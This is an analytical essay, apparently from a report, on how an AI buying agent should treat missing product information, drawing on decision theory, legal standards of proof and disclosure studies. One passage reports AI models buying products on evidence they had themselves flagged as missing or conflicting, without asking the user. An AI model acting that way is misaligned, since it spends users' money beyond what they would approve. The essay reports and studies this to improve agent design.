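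At a 17% chance of organic cotton, the same question is worth nothing, because the agent buys shirt A whatever the user answers. The question is also worth little if the agent can check the fact itself. With a perfect $1 check available, asking first adds only about 7 cents, because the agent can do well without knowing L. So an agent should generally look for the missing fact before asking the user.

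Few people know their L in dollars, but medical research offers a simpler way to ask. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* suggests asking doctors for the largest number of patients they would send for a biopsy to find one cancer. A doctor who answers "ten" has a threshold of 10%. A buying agent could ask, "If ten shirts made this claim, how many would have to be organic for you to take the $8 saving?"

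The agent should ask the user what a shirt of ordinary cotton would be worth to them. A user who says that an unproven shirt is worth $10 less to them has already allowed for the chance that it is organic. If the agent then applied its own 57%, it would count the doubt twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues identify this problem in medicine, where it arises when the same outcome enters both the probabilities and the values.

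A user's answer can also help the agent decide on later purchases. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) had 15 people play shoppers described to them and say, case by case, whether an agent should not buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. After 30 to 40 of a person's answers, a simple statistical model predicted with a median accuracy of 79% whether that person would allow an automatic purchase. A rule learned on clothing did poorly on hotels, but only one participant had given enough answers to test this. The formula predicts this result, since both G and L change with the product.

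### The standard inside ask-the-user

An ask-the-user policy still requires the developer to choose a standard of proof, because the developer has to decide when the agent asks. Shimizu and colleagues gave 16 AI models an otherwise suitable product whose reviews conflicted on the attribute the shopper cared about, or whose listing omitted it. When the user's standing instruction amounted to "buy only if certain, else ask", the models essentially never bought. When it amounted to "just buy the best match", they held back in only about 60% of cases, though individual models ranged from refusing nearly every time to buying nearly every time. In 60% of the purchases on weak evidence, the model had itself flagged the evidence as missing or conflicting, so flagging a gap evidently doesn't ensure that a model will ask about it.

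A separate trigger worked better. Before each purchase, a cheaper model read the product information and forced a confirmation if the information didn't settle the shopper's concern. This stopped every purchase on weak evidence and, under the most permissive instruction, needed about a quarter as many confirmations as always asking. The test cases made the gaps in the information quite explicit, so the trigger would probably miss more on real store pages.

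The choices an agent offers the user also affect the standard of proof. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classifies approval requests partly by which responses the user can choose and how much information they see. Suppose an organic shirt is worth $45 to a user and an ordinary one $5, and shirt B has a 57% chance of being organic. If the agent asks only "Buy shirt B for $22?", the user compares B with buying nothing. They stand to gain $23 or lose $17, so they should say yes if the chance that B is organic is above 43%, which it is. If the agent also offers shirt A, which is known to be organic, for $30, the threshold for B rises to 80% and the user should choose A. Leaving A out would cost this user about $9 on average, even though they approved the purchase.

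When the agent checks with the user also matters. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, modelled the trade-off between interrupting users and redoing work after an error. Of the 48 people who tried their method on multi-step tasks, 81% preferred checks along the way to a single check at the end, and tasks took about 14% less time. If an agent doesn't mention the cotton until checkout, it may have to start its search again.

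If the user doesn't reply, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the agent pause, having made clear in advance that it will. Horvitz's calendar assistant, LookOut, waited for a while, apologised and disappeared. Pausing excludes shirt B, but it also leaves the shopper without shirt A, which would have been worth $15 more than its price to the user above. An agent that buys B after an hour of silence is following default-to-accept. If it buys A instead, it is following default-to-exclude with a better fallback than pausing, provided the user agreed to it beforehand.

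Users who are asked often can also start approving without considering the question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding tool approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that review can become habitual. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure. If shoppers behave the same way, ask-the-user will have the same effect as default-to-accept but require an extra tap, and an agent that learns from those approvals will infer that its users don't care about proof.

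Some people want to be asked even when the evidence is complete. In the study by Shimizu and colleagues, participants withheld permission for an automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgments where the product fitted, the evidence was complete, the price was normal and the shopper could return it. The dollar calculation leaves out this preference.

### How courts set the same standard

Some legal scholars interpret standards of proof as probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they put the ordinary civil standard at anything over 50%, "clear and convincing evidence" at about 75% to 80%, and proof beyond reasonable doubt at 90% or 95%. They derive these figures from how bad each kind of error would be. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 90%. *Burden of Proof* compares this reasoning to a doctor's weighing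 of a treatment's benefits against its harms.

On this scale, the user who would lose $32 should hold shirt B's seller to roughly the "clear and convincing" standard. The user who would lose $2 needs much less proof than a civil court requires. An agent that demanded certainty would be stricter than a criminal court, since Canada's Supreme Court has said that proof beyond reasonable doubt "does not involve proof to an absolute certainty". An agent that accepts certificates also accepts less than certainty, because certifiers make mistakes.

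Scholars disagree about whether courts should vary the standard of proof from case to case. A buying agent has less reason to keep it fixed, because it works for one user, who bears the consequences of both kinds of error. It can also require stronger evidence about a dye than about cotton in the same order.

Some legal theorists add a second requirement, that the evidence be about as complete as a conscientious investigation would make it. This is useful for agents because a probability alone doesn't show how hard anyone looked. An agent that reaches 57% may have an easy check left to try if it has read only one listing, but probably doesn't if it has already searched the certifier's register and the maker's website.

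### Conditions the user won't trade

The formula assigns a dollar value to every condition, and some users would object to that. A person who has vowed to avoid leather, or who is boycotting a company, won't change their mind to save $8, or even $80. Setting L to infinity doesn't solve the problem, because the threshold becomes 100%, no evidence can reach it, and the agent buys nothing. He et al. ran into the same limit in training, where the penalty for a mistake grows without bound as the target approaches 100%.

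A lexical constraint works better. The agent first removes every product that fails the condition and only then compares prices, so no saving can make up for a failure. The agent still needs a standard of evidence for deciding which products fail. This should be a pass mark, such as a valid certificate from a body the user names. If the agent instead ranked products by how likely they were to be leather-free and used price only to break ties, it would pay any price to raise that likelihood from 99.0% to 99.1%.

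How much proof the agent should require depends on what the user has ruled out. Someone who has vowed never to knowingly buy leather may be satisfied with a reasonable search, but someone who has vowed never to wear it needs stronger proof. The agent can't tell which the user means from the words "no leather", so it has to ask, but only once.

Safety limits are different because the harm is usually finite and most people accept small risks elsewhere in their lives. In principle, 99.9% confidence would be enough for the dye allergy, but an agent can hardly tell 99% from 99.9%. A fixed rule about what proof is acceptable is therefore probably safer here too.

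Current models seem able to follow a fixed rule when they can see whether they have broken it. In tests by Shimizu and colleagues, models given permissive instructions bought an otherwise suitable product more than 90% of the time when it cost less than the shopper's stated limit, but only 0.4% of the time when it cost 20% more than the limit. The models could see the price, whereas nothing on a product page settles whether cotton is organic. A user with a firm condition may therefore do better to write "only with a certificate number you have looked up" than "only organic".

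### When nobody knows the probabilities

An agent may have no data on how often organic sellers don't mention that their shirts are organic. The figures of 17% and 39% also depend on which group of shirts the agent compares Shirt C with. It could use all cotton shirts, shirts under $20 or shirts from the same store, and the share of organic shirts may differ in each group. Legal scholars call this the reference class problem, and it has no general solution.

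The agent often doesn't need an exact figure. If the chance is between 17% and 39%, a user with a threshold of 80% should get shirt A, because the whole range is below that threshold. For a user with a threshold of 20%, the choice depends on where in the range the chance falls. Data on how often stores leave the field blank could narrow the range.

If the range still includes the threshold, the agent can use a worst-case rule and choose the product whose worst possible result is best. With no information, the worst result of buying shirt B is a loss of L, and the worst result of buying A is that the user misses a saving. The rule picks A whenever L is above zero, so it amounts to default-to-exclude. This is probably the best argument for that policy, but the rule can be expensive. For the user with an L of $2, rejecting a silent seller's $22 shirt avoids an average loss of 26 cents if the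 chance of organic cotton is 17%, but gives up an average gain of $1.87 if the chance is 39%.

Under a regret rule, the agent compares the most the user could regret buying with the most they could regret refusing, and chooses the option with the smaller maximum regret. Here it would buy the $22 shirt. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that medical researchers have also developed regret-based thresholds, partly because doctors' decisions don't fit the standard formula. When the agent knows nothing about the probability, the rule is to buy if G is larger than L. The user who would lose $2 gets shirt B, and the user who would lose $32 gets shirt A, just as they would if the agent believed the 57% figure.

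## Laboratory experiments on how people treat missing information

A developer who can't estimate how often silent sellers have good products might skip the calculation and have the agent copy shoppers. Researchers have studied how shoppers treat missing information since at least the 1970s, and their results seem to conflict. In some experiments people trust a silent seller too much, while in others they rate the product lower because information is missing, or refuse to buy anything.

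### Guessing what a silent sender is hiding

Jin and colleagues (2021) tested the unravelling argument with a very simple game. A computer draws a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and shows it to one player, the sender. The sender can report the number or stay silent, but can't lie or be vague. The other player, the receiver, then guesses the number and can guess in half steps, such as 2.5. Both players know these rules, so a receiver who gets no report knows that the sender chose to stay silent.

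The receiver earns more for a more accurate guess, and the sender earns more for a higher one:

receiver's payoff = 110 − 20 × |number − guess|^1.4

sender's payoff = 110 − 20 × (5 − guess)^1.4

In most sessions, 200 of these units were worth a dollar. If the number is 1 and the receiver guesses 1, the receiver earns 110 units and the sender loses 29. If the receiver guesses 3 instead, both earn about 57. In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher should report it, and receivers should guess 1 when the sender reports nothing.

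In the main sessions, 324 people, mostly undergraduates, played 45 rounds each with changing partners. Some kept one role throughout and others switched roles. One group learned the true number and their own payoff after every round, while the rest got no feedback. Senders reported more than 90% of the 4s and 5s and about 80% of the 3s, but only 44.5% of the 2s and 11% of the 1s. The table shows how receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment responded when senders reported nothing.

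| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 2s that senders reported | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Average number when the sender was silent | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess when the sender was silent | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Average excess of the guess, first 15 rounds | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Average excess of the guess, last 15 rounds | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

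Guesses after silence averaged above 2, so a sender with a 2 could do better by hiding it. Senders seemed to understand this. When the experimenters later asked them what receivers had guessed on average, senders in the two groups without feedback said 2.27 and 2.14, close to the truth. Receivers understood senders less well, thinking they had reported between 27% and 32% of the 2s when the real figures were between 42% and 50%. In the sessions with changing roles, participants played both sender and receiver, so having hidden low numbers themselves didn't make them suspicious enough of others.

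Receivers did about as badly, in percentage terms, on an extra guess that paid ten times as much. Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 212 people at New York University and found that guesses exceeded the truth by 0.45 (online appendix). They also found little sign that risk aversion or sympathy for the sender explained the high guesses.

With feedback after every round, guesses did improve. By the last 15 rounds the average guess was almost exactly right, and senders had responded by disclosing more. In the final five rounds they reported all of the 3s and two thirds of the 2s. Guesses didn't improve when the experimenters gave players a summary after round 45, even though it showed how many times everyone in the session had reported and hidden each number, which is enough to work out the average hidden number.

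Jin and colleagues therefore expect buyers to learn whether T-shirts keep their colour, but not how much fat a salad dressing contains. Whether cotton is organic is more like the fat content, so the first two columns of the table are the better guide.

Always assuming the worst wasn't the best strategy either. Given the reporting rates in the fixed-role sessions, a receiver who always answered silence with a guess of 1 would have earned about 92 units a round, compared with 95 for always guessing 1.5 and 75 for always guessing 3. Always guessing 1 would still have beaten the actual receivers. On the paper's measure, they fell 10.5% short of the best they could have done, while the rule would have fallen less than 4% short. The rule did well because about half of the silent senders had a 1. It would do much worse in a market where most organic sellers leave the listing's cotton field blank.

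### Choosing between products with different gaps

Nobody has a motive to hide anything in the experiments by Kivetz and Simonson (2000), in *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice*. They told people at an airport and a science museum that some product information might be missing, as in real life, and asked them to choose between two options. One set used these health clubs:

| | Club A | Club B | Club C |
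|---|---|---|---|
| Annual fee | $230 | $420 | Unavailable |
| Variety of machines | Average | Unavailable | Very good |
| Driving time | Unavailable | 6 minutes | 18 minutes |

Each pair of clubs has one attribute on which both have a value. For A and B it is the fee, and A is cheaper. For B and C it is the driving time, and B is nearer. For C and A it is the machines, and C's are better. In each pair, about two thirds of people chose the club that was better on the shared attribute: 66% chose A over B, 65% chose B over C, and 70% chose C over A. Circular preferences like these are called intransitive, and they don't establish which club is best.

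Because different people judged each pair of clubs, people who were each consistent but had different tastes could have produced almost the same percentages. Results from people who judged all three pairs are stronger evidence. Among the 94 who did so for laptops, 28% had circular preferences in the predicted direction, and one person had them in the reverse direction. For yogurts and cordless phones, 14% and 12% had circular preferences in the predicted direction, and almost nobody had them in the reverse direction.

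When a club, yogurt or phone was worse on the shared attribute, people's written reasons cited its missing value against it 20% of the time, compared with 10% when the same option was better. People excused the missing value in 12% of cases when the option was better and 1% when it was worse. "Usually driving time is not a problem for me," one person wrote. People seem to have picked a favourite from the attribute they could compare, then decided how much the missing value mattered.

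People can't have been treating each blank as an average value, though that would be a simpler explanation. When Kivetz and Simonson replaced the laptops' blanks with values near the middle of the range, preferences still went in a circle, but in the opposite direction. The original pattern persisted when they removed the "information unavailable" labels and described each laptop in a sentence.

In 1974 Slovic and MacPhillamy found that people comparing students' test scores also gave extra weight to shared attributes, and that warnings, feedback and money did not reduce this effect. Kivetz and Simonson reduced it somewhat by asking people to rate the importance of each attribute before they saw the options. This lowered the estimated share of circular preferences from 31% to 20% for laptops but barely changed it for yogurts. The effect was also weaker among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

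In the T-shirt example, every listing gives a price. Shirt C costs $18 and shirt A costs $30, but only A's listing has information about the cotton. If these results carry over, many shoppers would lean towards C and tell themselves that the cotton doesn't matter much. The same shoppers might treat the missing information as a serious problem if C were the more expensive shirt.

### Filling in the blank, or walking away

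Real shoppers can also leave without buying. In *How Inferences about Missing Attributes Decrease the Tendency to Defer Choice*, Gunasti and Ross (2009) let people choose nothing when they were shown health clubs, wireless plans and laptops. According to the publisher's summary, *Filling in the blanks* (2008), 31% chose nothing when information was missing. Fewer chose nothing when the experimenters first asked them to infer the missing values. Subtler prompts had the same effect, and people who made inferences without any prompt were also more likely to buy.

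The prompts gave people no new facts about the products. Whether the extra purchases were good ones depends on how accurate the inferences were and what people would have given up by not buying, and the rise in purchases doesn't show either. The summary presents the result as advice for marketers, who could use sales staff or in-store displays to covertly prompt shoppers to infer the missing information.

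*The effects of compensatory inferences for attributes* (Gunasti and Ross, 2015) studied shoppers who try to balance rival products. If a product looks worse on the listed attributes, they assume it does well on the missing one. Such a shopper might assume that a shirt with a dull design and no fibre information has good cotton. Kivetz and Simonson saw nearly the opposite, with the missing information counting against the weaker option. Balancing makes sense if products at the same price tend to be about equally good overall, but a seller with something to hide would benefit from it.

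A third response is to play safe. People tend to favour a middle option, a tendency called the compromise effect. For example, a shop that sells a six-inch cake for $10 and an eight-inch cake for $15 can make the eight-inch cake more popular by adding a ten-inch one for $20. *The effect of incomplete information on the compromise effect* (Chuang, Kao and colleagues, 2012) tested whether missing information strengthens this tendency. In the study, 252 students saw two or three vacuum cleaners, either with full information or with a different attribute left out of each model's description. Adding the third model raised the middle one's share from 50% to 67% with full information, and from 47% to 83% with incomplete information. Results for waxing machines were similar, and the students' reported uncertainty seemed to account for the difference.

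The effect depended on people having to choose a product. In a second study, 400 students saw the same products, and half of them could decline to buy. In that half, adding a third vacuum cleaner lowered the middle model's share from 55% to 34% when some product information was missing, and from 56% to 29% when none was. The missing information no longer gave the middle model a significant advantage. The students who had to choose showed the original effect again.

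In a third study, Chuang and colleagues asked some of 336 business students to infer the missing values before choosing. Among these students, the middle vacuum cleaner gained 15 percentage points when the third model was added, compared with 39 points among students who were not given this instruction. The students who made inferences also reported less uncertainty (4.2 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale), although they had added only their own guesses.

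If the agent showed a user only shirts A, B and C, shirt B, the one with the unverifiable claim, would be the middle option at $22. An uncertain user might choose it because it is in the middle.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Part of the conflict disappears because people can discount missing information and still not discount it enough. In Jin and colleagues' game, a receiver who ignored the sender's motives would respond to silence by guessing 3, the average of all the numbers. Real receivers guessed about 2.2, which was lower than 3 but still above the right answer of about 1.7. Similarly, a shopper who lowers her estimate of the chance that shirt C is organic from 40% to 30%, when the evidence supports 17%, discounts the shirt but still trusts its seller too much. Choices between health clubs can't reveal this kind of error, because nobody knows the right choice.

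People's guesses about missing information also depend on how obvious the gap is. In *Mind The (Information) Gap*, Sah and Read report six experiments in which consumers failed to distinguish information that a seller had deliberately withheld from information that was missing for some other reason. Even when people noticed that a seller had withheld something, they guessed generously about what it was. They assumed the worst only when the experimenters made the omission very obvious and people could compare several profiles side by side. This fits the game, in which receivers knew about the omission but saw only one sender at a time.

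Sah and Read use a student's grades to show that people can interpret missing information in several ways. A student reports two As and a B and leaves out a fourth grade. A fully suspicious employer assumes an F, and an employer who doesn't notice the gap judges only the three reported grades. One who notices but suspects nothing might fill in the average. Another might assume that the student listed the best three grades, which makes the fourth a B at most. An experimenter can make any of these interpretations more natural by changing the instructions or the layout.

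In some settings, missing information makes people suspicious. Sah and Read cite work by John, Barasz and Norton in which people assumed the worst about individuals who chose not to answer a personal question, such as whether they had ever cheated on a tax return. A blank in a product listing is easier to overlook or excuse than a refusal to answer. In an older experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey, buyers bidding for assets also came to assume the worst, but only after several rounds.

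Researchers have disagreed about whether people infer missing values. As Kivetz and Simonson recount, Meyer proposed in 1981 that a missing value makes an option less attractive, Johnson and Levin suggested in 1985 that people infer the value, and Simmons and Lynch found in 1991 that they often don't. Differences in measurement probably explain some of this disagreement. Kivetz and Simonson counted the inferences that people mentioned in their explanations, and found them for only 6% to 17% of missing values, depending on the product. Chuang and colleagues asked people afterwards whether they had made any inferences, and 67% of those who hadn't been told to make them said they had. Asking directly may prompt people to say yes, but people may also make inferences that they never mention.

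Most of these experiments used students or passers-by, and the choices were mostly hypothetical, except in the number game. Someone spending real money might look harder for the missing value, but participants had no way to look for it.

### Human choices as a model for the agent's default

A recorded purchase reflects both what the shopper wanted and what the shopper believed. Suppose a developer trains an agent on thousands of purchases of shirts like C. The shoppers may not have cared about organic cotton, or they may have cared and been too trusting. An agent that copies the overly trusting shoppers will repeat their mistake as if it were a preference. It is safer to ask the user how bad ordinary cotton would be and use data on sellers to estimate how likely it is.

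Players in the experiments who saw how often others had hidden each number didn't guess any better, but a buying agent can put such counts into Bayes' rule. For shirts, someone would first have to trace the cotton in a sample to find out how often sellers leave out each origin.

Average human behaviour is also a poor target for an agent. When Jin and colleagues estimated how naive each receiver was, most were close to one of two extremes, either allowing for the senders' motives or hardly considering them. An agent fitted to the average guess would be moderately suspicious, which few of the players were.

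Circular preferences would cause more trouble in software than in a person who rarely shops for a health club. Suppose an agent has learned the majority choices from the health-club experiment and compares clubs two at a time, keeping the winner. If it starts with A and B, it keeps A, then drops A for C. If it starts with B and C, it ends with A, and if it starts with C and A, it ends with B. The last club compared always wins, so a store that controls the order of its search results would control the purchase. An agent can avoid this by giving each product a single score that doesn't depend on the other products and that includes an explicit estimate for any missing information.

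An agent that learns from a user's past orders may misjudge what the user cares about. Kivetz and Simonson had people make two choices between products with missing information, then one choice with full information. In the last choice, people still favoured the attribute that had been easy to compare earlier. When the products were yogurts, their shares differed by 26 percentage points depending on which attribute that was, and by 23 points when unrelated tasks came in between. A user whose past orders suggest they care mostly about price may have relied on it only because stores always publish prices.

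The experiments are more useful as a guide to how the agent should question the user. If people decide how much a missing detail matters after they have found a favourite, the agent should ask how much organic cotton matters before it shows any shirts. It should also be careful with its own guesses. A message such as "the cotton is probably organic" could make the user more willing to buy, as prompted inferences did in Gunasti and Ross's experiments, even if the agent has no evidence for it. Giving the evidence with the estimate and including "buy nothing" among the choices would make the user less susceptible to this effect and to the tendency to choose the middle option.

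## Field studies of undisclosed quality and products without reviews

Unlike the experimenters in the number game, researchers who study real markets seldom know what a silent seller is hiding. The most useful field studies therefore come from markets where someone else measured the quality of products whose sellers disclosed nothing.

### Salad dressings without labels

Until a 1990 US law made nutrition labels compulsory on most packaged food, manufacturers could choose whether to print one. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, studied salad dressings using labels and supermarket scanner data from before and after the change. Under the voluntary system, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the fattier ones didn't, so a shopper could safely conclude that an unlabelled bottle was not low in fat. But fat content varied widely among the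 unlabelled dressings, and shoppers couldn't tell from the missing label which were the fattiest. After labels became compulsory, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly.

If shoppers had already assumed the worst about every unlabelled bottle, the new labels would have given them no reason to drop the fattiest ones. But shoppers may not have been too trusting overall, because someone who correctly guessed the average fat content of unlabelled dressings would still have underestimated the fattiest and overestimated the leanest.

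Assuming the worst is also harder for fat than for some other attributes. Variyam (2005), in *Nutrition Labeling in the Food-Away-From-Home Sector*, points out that a shopper who sees no figure for fibre can assume there is none, whereas fat has no such natural limit. Organic cotton is like fibre, because the worst case is a shirt that contains none. Delivery time is more like fat, because an agent that assumes the worst has to decide how late a delivery could be.

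Sellers sometimes leave out information because they have little to gain from disclosing it. The US Department of Agriculture encouraged shops and producers to provide nutrition labels for raw meat and poultry voluntarily, and Variyam reports participation of 58% in 1996 and 55% in 1999. One possible reason many didn't take part is that producers of plain chicken breasts can't do much to make theirs nutritionally different from anyone else's. When products differ this little, a buying agent can infer almost nothing from a missing label.

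### Restaurants that could hide their grades

In October 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona introduced restaurant hygiene grades from A to D. Just before each routine inspection, the inspector asked whether the restaurant wanted a grade, which the county would post online. The county inspected good and bad restaurants alike and published their violations either way, so Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, could work out what grades the restaurants that declined would have received.

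Restaurants agreed to have their grade posted in 58% of inspections. Better restaurants agreed more often, as disclosure theory predicts. They agreed in 66% of the inspections that earned an A, 49% of those that earned a B, and 30% of those that earned a C or D. But 49% of the hidden grades were still As. By the study's counts, about 60% of all inspections earned an A, so learning that a restaurant had declined should have lowered a diner's estimate of the chance of an A only from about 60% to 49%. If a user had asked for an A restaurant, an agent that excluded every restaurant that declined would have been wrong to exclude about half of them.

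Some good restaurants may have declined for ordinary reasons. For example, the manager might have been out when the inspector arrived, and declining was the default. But the cleanest A restaurants agreed less often than weaker A restaurants (60% compared with 67%). Bederson and colleagues think some of them were countersignalling, or staying silent to distinguish themselves from competitors eager to prove their quality. A job candidate with a superb recommendation might leave out good exam grades for the same reason. If this is right, missing information is weaker evidence of poor quality when a seller has a strong reputation than when the seller is unknown.

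Jin told the American Economic Association that the Maricopa system left too much for diners to infer. An agent could have calculated the missing grade, because the violations were one click away and the county's grading chart was on the same page. Before an agent treats an attribute as missing, it should check whether the seller or a public body has published the facts that determine it.

The Maricopa figures show which restaurants did not disclose, but not how diners reacted. The best evidence on diners' reactions comes from Los Angeles County, which began issuing A, B and C cards in January 1998. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display their cards, while others let them choose. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspection results with quarterly tax records for 13,544 restaurants.

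Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to changes in its hygiene. Where display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at A restaurants and 0.7% at B restaurants, and fell by 1% at C restaurants. Where display was optional, revenue rose by 3.3% at A restaurants, and B and C restaurants did not do significantly worse than A restaurants. If diners had been suspicious of restaurants with no card in the window, they would have avoided them, and B and C restaurants would have done worse whether or not they displayed their cards.

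Jin and Leslie suspect that diners thought a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection. They didn't measure what diners believed, but news coverage had stressed that display was compulsory, and at first a restaurant without a card usually was still waiting. Restaurants had no card to display about 85% of the time in the first three months of 1998, and 4% of the time in the last three. An agent that learns a harmless explanation for a blank field should keep checking whether it still holds, particularly after a store or regulator introduces a new field.

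The cards may also have made inspectors more lenient. After the county introduced them, far more restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. Jin and Leslie think the most plausible explanation is that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. An agent that relies on a pass mark should expect some products just above it to be no better than those just below.

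Other researchers have disputed the study's most famous result, that the cards reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California a few years earlier and was fading when the cards arrived. Orange County introduced no grades, yet its salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, twice the fall in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading, they found the same apparent benefit. Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, maintained that admissions fell relative to central and northern California, but agreed that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant. The health benefit is therefore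 doubtful, but Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the revenue figures, which are the ones that bear on whether buyers notice when a seller doesn't disclose quality.

A later project, *Digitizing Disclosure*, suggests that buyers respond more when they see the information as they choose. It reports that after the review site Yelp began showing San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions fell by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to the others, and by a further 9% when Yelp added a warning to the worst ones. An agent that finds a bad score on a city website should put it next to the restaurant's name when it makes a recommendation, since a link may not have much effect.

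### Films that critics couldn't see

Film studios normally show a film to critics before it opens, but sometimes they withhold it. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) examined 1,414 films that opened widely in the US between 2000 and 2009, of which studios had withheld 163. Critics reviewed the withheld films after they opened and gave them an average score of 30 out of 100. None reached 67.

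Audiences don't seem to have inferred that films withheld from critics were likely to be worse. In an earlier paper on the same question, *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found that withheld films earned 10% to 30% more in the US than comparable films that critics had seen before release. Viewers also rated the withheld films about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than other films of similar quality, which suggests that viewers had expected them to be better. The extra revenue was smaller in Mexico, where films tended to open after the American reviews had appeared.

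Studios chose which films to withhold, so something else could have caused part of the difference. For example, a studio might withhold a terrible film with a brilliant trailer, and that film might have done well regardless. If that were the explanation, withheld films with unusually large marketing budgets should have done especially well, but they did worse. A bigger problem is that the effect was not statistically significant for 2000 to 2005, when studios withheld only about 6% of films. It was much stronger from 2006 to 2009, when they withheld about 18%. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios learned how little audiences minded faster than audiences learned to be suspicious.

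A studio's refusal to show a film to critics was a much stronger sign of poor quality than a Maricopa County restaurant's silence about its grade. Studios showed critics nearly every good film, so a refusal was unusual. In Maricopa, silence was the default, and a third of the A-grade restaurants stayed silent. An agent that can't trace a sample of silent sellers' products could at least find out how many reputable sellers in the category publish the attribute, and whether staying silent takes a deliberate decision.

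### A product nobody has bought yet

When a studio withholds a film from critics, the film has no rating on its opening day. Shirt D, the certified shirt with no reviews, has no rating either, but possibly because nobody has bought it yet. Its maker may have nothing to hide, so the agent needs another way to fill in the missing rating.

It can start from how similar products turned out and adjust as ratings arrive. Statisticians call the starting belief a prior, and one convenient way to express it is as a number of imaginary ratings:

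estimate = (good ratings in the prior + good ratings received) ÷ (all ratings in the prior + all ratings received)

Suppose new shirts in this price range usually satisfy about 80% of buyers, and the agent gives that fact as much weight as ten ratings, eight of them good. For a shirt with three good ratings out of three, the estimated satisfaction rate is (8 + 3) ÷ (10 + 3), or about 0.85. The table compares this method with a filter that requires at least 50 reviews.

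| Ratings received | Share that are good | Estimated chance of satisfaction | Passes a 50-review minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | 0.80 | No |
| 3 good out of 3 | 100% | 0.85 | No |
| 180 good out of 200 | 90% | 0.90 | Yes |
| 100 good out of 200 | 50% | 0.51 | Yes |

Sorting by the share of good ratings would put the shirt with three reviews first, on very little evidence. The filter would instead reject two shirts that would probably be fine and, unless the agent also sets a minimum rating, keep one that disappoints half its buyers.

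Filtering out shirt D also requires a strong assumption about its quality. Suppose shirt A has 180 good ratings out of 200, and a badly made shirt is worth $30 less to the user than a well-made one. A's chance of being well made is ten percentage points higher than D's, which is worth $3 on average. But D costs $6 less, so it's the better buy. Excluding D would make sense only if its chance of being well made were below 70%, and the agent has no evidence for a figure that low.

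The prior matters much more when a product has no reviews. To estimate it, a developer could follow a group of shirts from the day they went on sale and see how buyers eventually rated them. The group should include shirts that sellers later withdrew, because a prior based only on shirts still on sale would be too optimistic. A new shirt from an established maker may deserve a better prior than one from an unknown maker. The longer a shirt has been on sale without a review, the more likely it is that buyers have avoided it for some reason. If the shop lets sellers switch reviews off, the seller may also be withholding them.

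With the prior used here, an estimate of 0.80 for shirt D leaves about a 23% chance that it would satisfy more than 90% of its buyers and about a 7% chance that it would satisfy fewer than 60%. Someone who buys a single shirt can ignore this uncertainty, because the chance of getting a good one is 80% regardless, but it matters when later shoppers can learn from the purchase.

### Who pays for the first review

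Suppose shirt D costs $30, the same as shirt A. A buyer who chooses D now loses $3 on average, so an agent acting for one user should buy A. But if 1,000 people want a shirt, it could be worth having 20 of them try D and rate it. Those 20 would lose $60 in total. There's about a 9% chance that all 20 would be satisfied, which would raise the estimate for D to 93%, and the other 980 shoppers would then each gain $1 on average by switching. The trial is therefore worth about $87 on average to those 980 shoppers, which is more than the $60 it costs, but the 20 who took the risk get none of that benefit.

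Human shoppers partly solve this problem because their tastes differ. D gets its 20 ratings if only 2% of the 1,000 enjoy trying new brands, but if all 1,000 use agents that require 50 reviews, it gets none and will still have none next year. The rule would keep D out even at $24, the price at which it was the better buy for each user. A developer who tests the filter on one user at a time would miss most of this harm, because the test wouldn't include the good products that never got their first ratings.

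Employers face the same problem with inexperienced workers. A firm that hires one bears the risk, while the worker and later employers benefit from what the firm learns. Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, tested this on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work. According to Pallais's trial registration, 3,767 people who asked for $3 an hour or less applied for ten-hour data-entry jobs. She hired 952 workers at random and gave some of them a detailed public evaluation and others a brief one. Because she chose them at random, the hired workers should have been no better on average than the rest, but they did substantially better at finding work afterwards, and a detailed evaluation helped further. Pallais concluded that, under plausible assumptions, the experiment's benefits to the market exceeded its cost, so employers had been passing over some workers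 they should have hired.

Paying for reviews may not be enough to help a newcomer. Andrey Fradkin and David Holtz analysed a randomised experiment in which Airbnb offered some guests a coupon for reviewing a listing that had no reviews. The offer produced more reviews, which were more negative on average, but it didn't increase nights sold or the listings' revenue. Airbnb's guests had already stayed at these places, whereas Pallais gave workers a job they would not otherwise have had. A newcomer that agents exclude is probably held back more by the lack of a first sale than by the lack of a first review.

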